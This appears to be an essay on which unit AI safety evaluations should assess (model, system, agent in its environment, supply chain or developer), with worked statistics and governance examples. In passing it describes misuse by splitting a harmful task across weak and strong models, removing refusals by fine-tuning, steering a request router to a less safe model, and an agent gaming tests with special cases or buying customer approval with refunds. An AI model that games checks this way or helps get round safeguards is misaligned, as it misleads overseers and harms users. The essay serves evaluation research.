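Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the model as the unit for assessing safety in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. In their example, a model may write the same persuasive email for a marketing department as for a criminal who wants the recipient's password. The harm depends on the link in the email and what it leads to, which the model may never receive. An email provider can scan the link and block the sender, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model.

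Attackers can also combine models, as Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A weak model without safeguards splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, a strong model answers them, and the weak model assembles the result. The strong model does the difficult part of the work, even though it could pass every refusal test.

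*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about capability for more practical reasons. It recommends testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, when comparing AI with people on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The researchers expect that isolating the model will become increasingly impractical, because developers often don't disclose how a system's parts fit together and the parts may not be separable. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the product performs with its tools.

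They admit that this has drawbacks. It makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz would then measure how well each side searches.

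It is better to run the quiz with and without search and report both scores. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils will get correct dates needs the score with search, while someone who wants to know what a thief could do with the weights on an isolated computer needs the score without it. A system score alone can also understate the model's ability, as when Wiedmann and colleagues' agents relied on a weak medical specialist and did much worse than the bare model.

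Narayanan and Kapoor are right that whether an output causes harm usually depends on its context, but their title goes too far if it means that changing the model makes little difference to safety. A model that lacks knowledge about viruses cannot supply it to any product, and Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents suggest that models differ in how readily they stop when their target turns out to be real. There are also too many systems for anyone to test them all, so a warning about the model may be the only one most builders receive.

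### The agent in its environment

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that once a model acts, evaluators should study the "agent-in-environment". They compare two agents asked to repair a program. One adds special cases so that the supplied tests pass, and the other fixes the underlying fault. Both get full marks, but only the second repair will work for the next user.

In symbols, *M* is the score and *φ* is the property we care about, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if two agents *A* and *B* exist for which

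*M*(*A*) = *M*(*B*) but *φ*(*A*) ≠ *φ*(*B*)

A behavioural test adds a second measurement, taken from the record of the agent's actions, that differs whenever *φ* differs. For the repair, this measurement might combine the size of the edit with the number of special cases. Neither would meet this demanding definition alone, because a long edit can be a bad repair and some good repairs contain special cases.

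Testers can also change the environment one feature at a time. Cherep and others intercepted the web pages an online shop sent to a shopping agent, and altered the prices, ratings and nudges that shops use to influence customers. Leading agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers are. In a test with one unchanging shop, an agent might have bought a sensible product without testers learning why it chose it.

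Cherep and colleagues argue that even a customer with a working program has reason to care how the agent produced it, because the method is often the best evidence of what the agent will do when conditions change. They would keep ordinary benchmarks, which work well when the score captures the property of interest.

The environment is a more serious problem, because no laboratory can reproduce all the websites, colleagues, attackers and other agents it contains. Varying the environment systematically shows which features matter, but only among those the testers thought to vary. Before the Hugging Face attack, a tester might easily have varied task difficulty without ever varying the number of other agents that could reach the same package store.

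### The supply chain

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, discuss harm that arises from interactions between components. In their example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report. Ordinary stress has become a high-priority case, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended.

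A system can fail even when its classifier is accurate. Suppose employees send 100,000 messages, of which 50 describe a real crisis. The classifier detects all 50 and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Its supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but it still produces about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 5% of the flagged messages are real crises. If the next component treats every flag as a diagnosis, the system will produce about 1,000 unnecessary reports, a fault that an evaluation of the language model would not find.

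Testing the finished chatbot might reveal the false reports but not their source. Each company generally sees and controls only its own part. Publishing the language model's weights would help auditors examine that model, but they would still know little about the database, the classifier or the rule that joins them.

Auditing every combination would be impossible. Ten components with two settings each already give 1,024 configurations, and agents can choose new tools while they run. Neumann and Singh also concede that disclosure can be risky, because an attacker could use a published safety prompt to find a way around it. Their paper proposes a research programme and does not measure how often cascades cause harm.

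But auditors could do a lot without testing every combination. If each company recorded what its component received, what it changed and what it passed on, an investigator could trace a false report back to the classifier's flag. Such records would also help to assign responsibility. In the PocketOS accident, investigators could point to a token with too much access and a missing delay, so some chains are easier to trace than Neumann and Singh's account might suggest.

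### The developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for the most advanced AI should focus on the large companies that develop it instead of on particular models or uses. A law could apply, for example, to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year, so small firms would know they were exempt. It could then cover how a company protects its weights, uses unreleased models and responds to warning signs.

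The events of 2026 support much of this. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model and warning signs that OpenAI's staff failed to connect. Training compute, the usual measure of a model's size, is also becoming less useful. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. California's definition of a frontier model requires more than that. A law that regulated each model separately could miss most of these releases, while one based on research spending would still cover Anthropic.

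Some promises also make sense only for a company, and nobody could check them by testing a model. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

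A spending threshold can miss a small company that makes a dangerous model at little cost by fine-tuning a powerful open-weight model or training on a stronger model's outputs. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by adding a test of the model's capabilities, but then they would again need reliable model evaluations. A large company might also try to move risky work into a smaller affiliate, so the law would have to count spending across the whole group.

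Good procedures also don't guarantee a good product, since a careful developer can still sell a chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy. And outsiders have to find out whether the developer follows its procedures. Kaplan wants independent auditors to work inside the labs, where they could check measurements of models that outsiders cannot reach. That would make claims about a developer much easier to believe, though a shop would still have to test its own chatbot.

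### Choosing a unit from the claim

Since each unit suits some claims, evaluators can begin with the claim and answer four questions:

1. **What decision depends on it?** CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of whether a model can produce something from tests of whether access to it changes what people achieve. A developer comparing two models may need only the first kind. A government worried about biological attacks also needs the second. In one early study that CSET cites, the participants' expertise affected their attack plans more than access to a language model did.
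2. **Which parts will stay the same?** These might be the weights, a version of the harness or a limit on payments. A part is fixed only if somebody has the power to keep it fixed and has agreed to do so.
3. **Who can change the rest?** If a supplier can, a contract can require notice. If an attacker can, the test has to assume an unfavourable change.
4. **Which change would void the result?** The report should name it in advance, so that the people who rely on the claim know when to ask for a new test.

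Let *R*(*m*, *h*, *e*) be the rate of harm with model *m*, harness *h* and environment *e*. A claim that the rate is below *r* means that

*R*(*m*, *h*, *e*) < *r*

for every combination that the claim leaves open. A company that fixes all three has only one combination to test, but any change could void the result. A developer that fixes only the model makes a claim about every harness and environment in which people might use it. It can't test them all, so it has to search for the worst.

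The table applies the four questions to four products.

| | Open-weight release | Customer-service product | Coding agent with network access | Product behind a request router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to publish the weights | Whether a shop lets it answer customers and issue refunds | Whether a company lets it work unattended | Whether a school buys it for pupils |
| What stays the same | The published file, but not the copies people make and alter | Tools, limits and instructions, until the shop changes them | The harness version and permission rules, if the company controls them | Little except the product name, unless the contract fixes more |
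| Who can change the rest | Anyone with a copy | The model's supplier, staff who edit the documents, and customers | Employees, websites, software suppliers and other agents | The provider |
| What voids the result | A much better harness or fine-tuning method | A new model, tool, policy document or refund limit | A new model, tool or access token, or more agents | A new model or a change to the router |
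| What to assess | The model, in strong harnesses and after hostile fine-tuning | The whole system | The agent in realistic environments, alone and in groups | Each model the router can choose, and the product as a whole |

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to allow for harnesses and training methods that do not exist yet. The claim that the model refuses dangerous requests gives little assurance, because users can remove the refusals with a little extra training. The claim that the model lacks the knowledge needed to fulfil them should hold for longer, although users can add knowledge through training or a search tool.

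The decision also depends on what people can already get. If *P* is the rate at which novices succeed at a dangerous task, the added risk is roughly

*U* = *P*(with the new model) − *P*(with the best existing alternative)

Suppose novices succeed 32% of the time with the new model. Publishing it adds 2 percentage points if they already succeed 30% of the time with another open-weight model, but 27 if their best alternative is a search engine, with which they succeed 5% of the time. The developer could reasonably make different decisions in these two cases, even with identical test results for its own model.

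The shop can make some claims about its customer-service product that don't depend on the model. If the refund software allows at most $500 per refund and $5,000 per day, the shop can't lose more than $5,000 a day through that tool, whatever the model does. For this claim, the shop only needs to test that the limits work and can't be bypassed. It can then change the model without repeating that test.

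The claim that the product describes the refund policy correctly 98% of the time is much less durable. It depends on the model, the instructions and the documents, so the shop should test again when any of them changes. Customer ratings would not be enough, because an agent could satisfy customers by offering immediate compensation to everyone who complains, as Cherep and colleagues imagine. The shop would have to compare refunds with the merits of each complaint to notice this.

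To test the coding agent, the company could vary three features of its environment: whether the network is open, whether a powerful access token is within reach, and whether other agents are present. This gives eight conditions. If the agent does nothing harmful in 300 runs under one condition, its true rate of harmful runs there is probably below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Covering all eight conditions this way takes 2,400 runs. When several agents share an environment, the group counts as one run because its members influence each other.

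Even this would be weak assurance for a company that starts 10,000 runs a month, since a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 harmful runs a month. For actions like deleting a database, the company needs a limit outside the model, such as an access token that doesn't permit deletion. It also has to rely on the developer to report incidents at other customers, because an accident in one customer's network may be the first sign of a danger to the rest.

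A school assessing a product that routes requests to different models needs separate calculations for average quality and for misuse. It can measure average quality by testing the product with the router on, using the sort of questions its pupils ask. For misuse, it should assume that a determined pupil may learn which wording sends a request to the least safe model.

In OpenAI's launch tests on non-violent crime, GPT-5's fast model gave unsafe output 6.6% of the time and its reasoning model 0.5%. If the router sent 90% of such requests to the reasoning model, the average would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6.6, or about 1.1%. A pupil who could always reach the fast model would get unsafe output 6.6% of the time, about six times the average.

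The provider can replace either model after the school has bought the product, so the contract should require notice of such changes. If the provider refuses, the school can ask the product the same 200 questions every week. A fall from 95% correct to 85% would be too large to blame on chance, and the school should then test the product again, even if its name had not changed.
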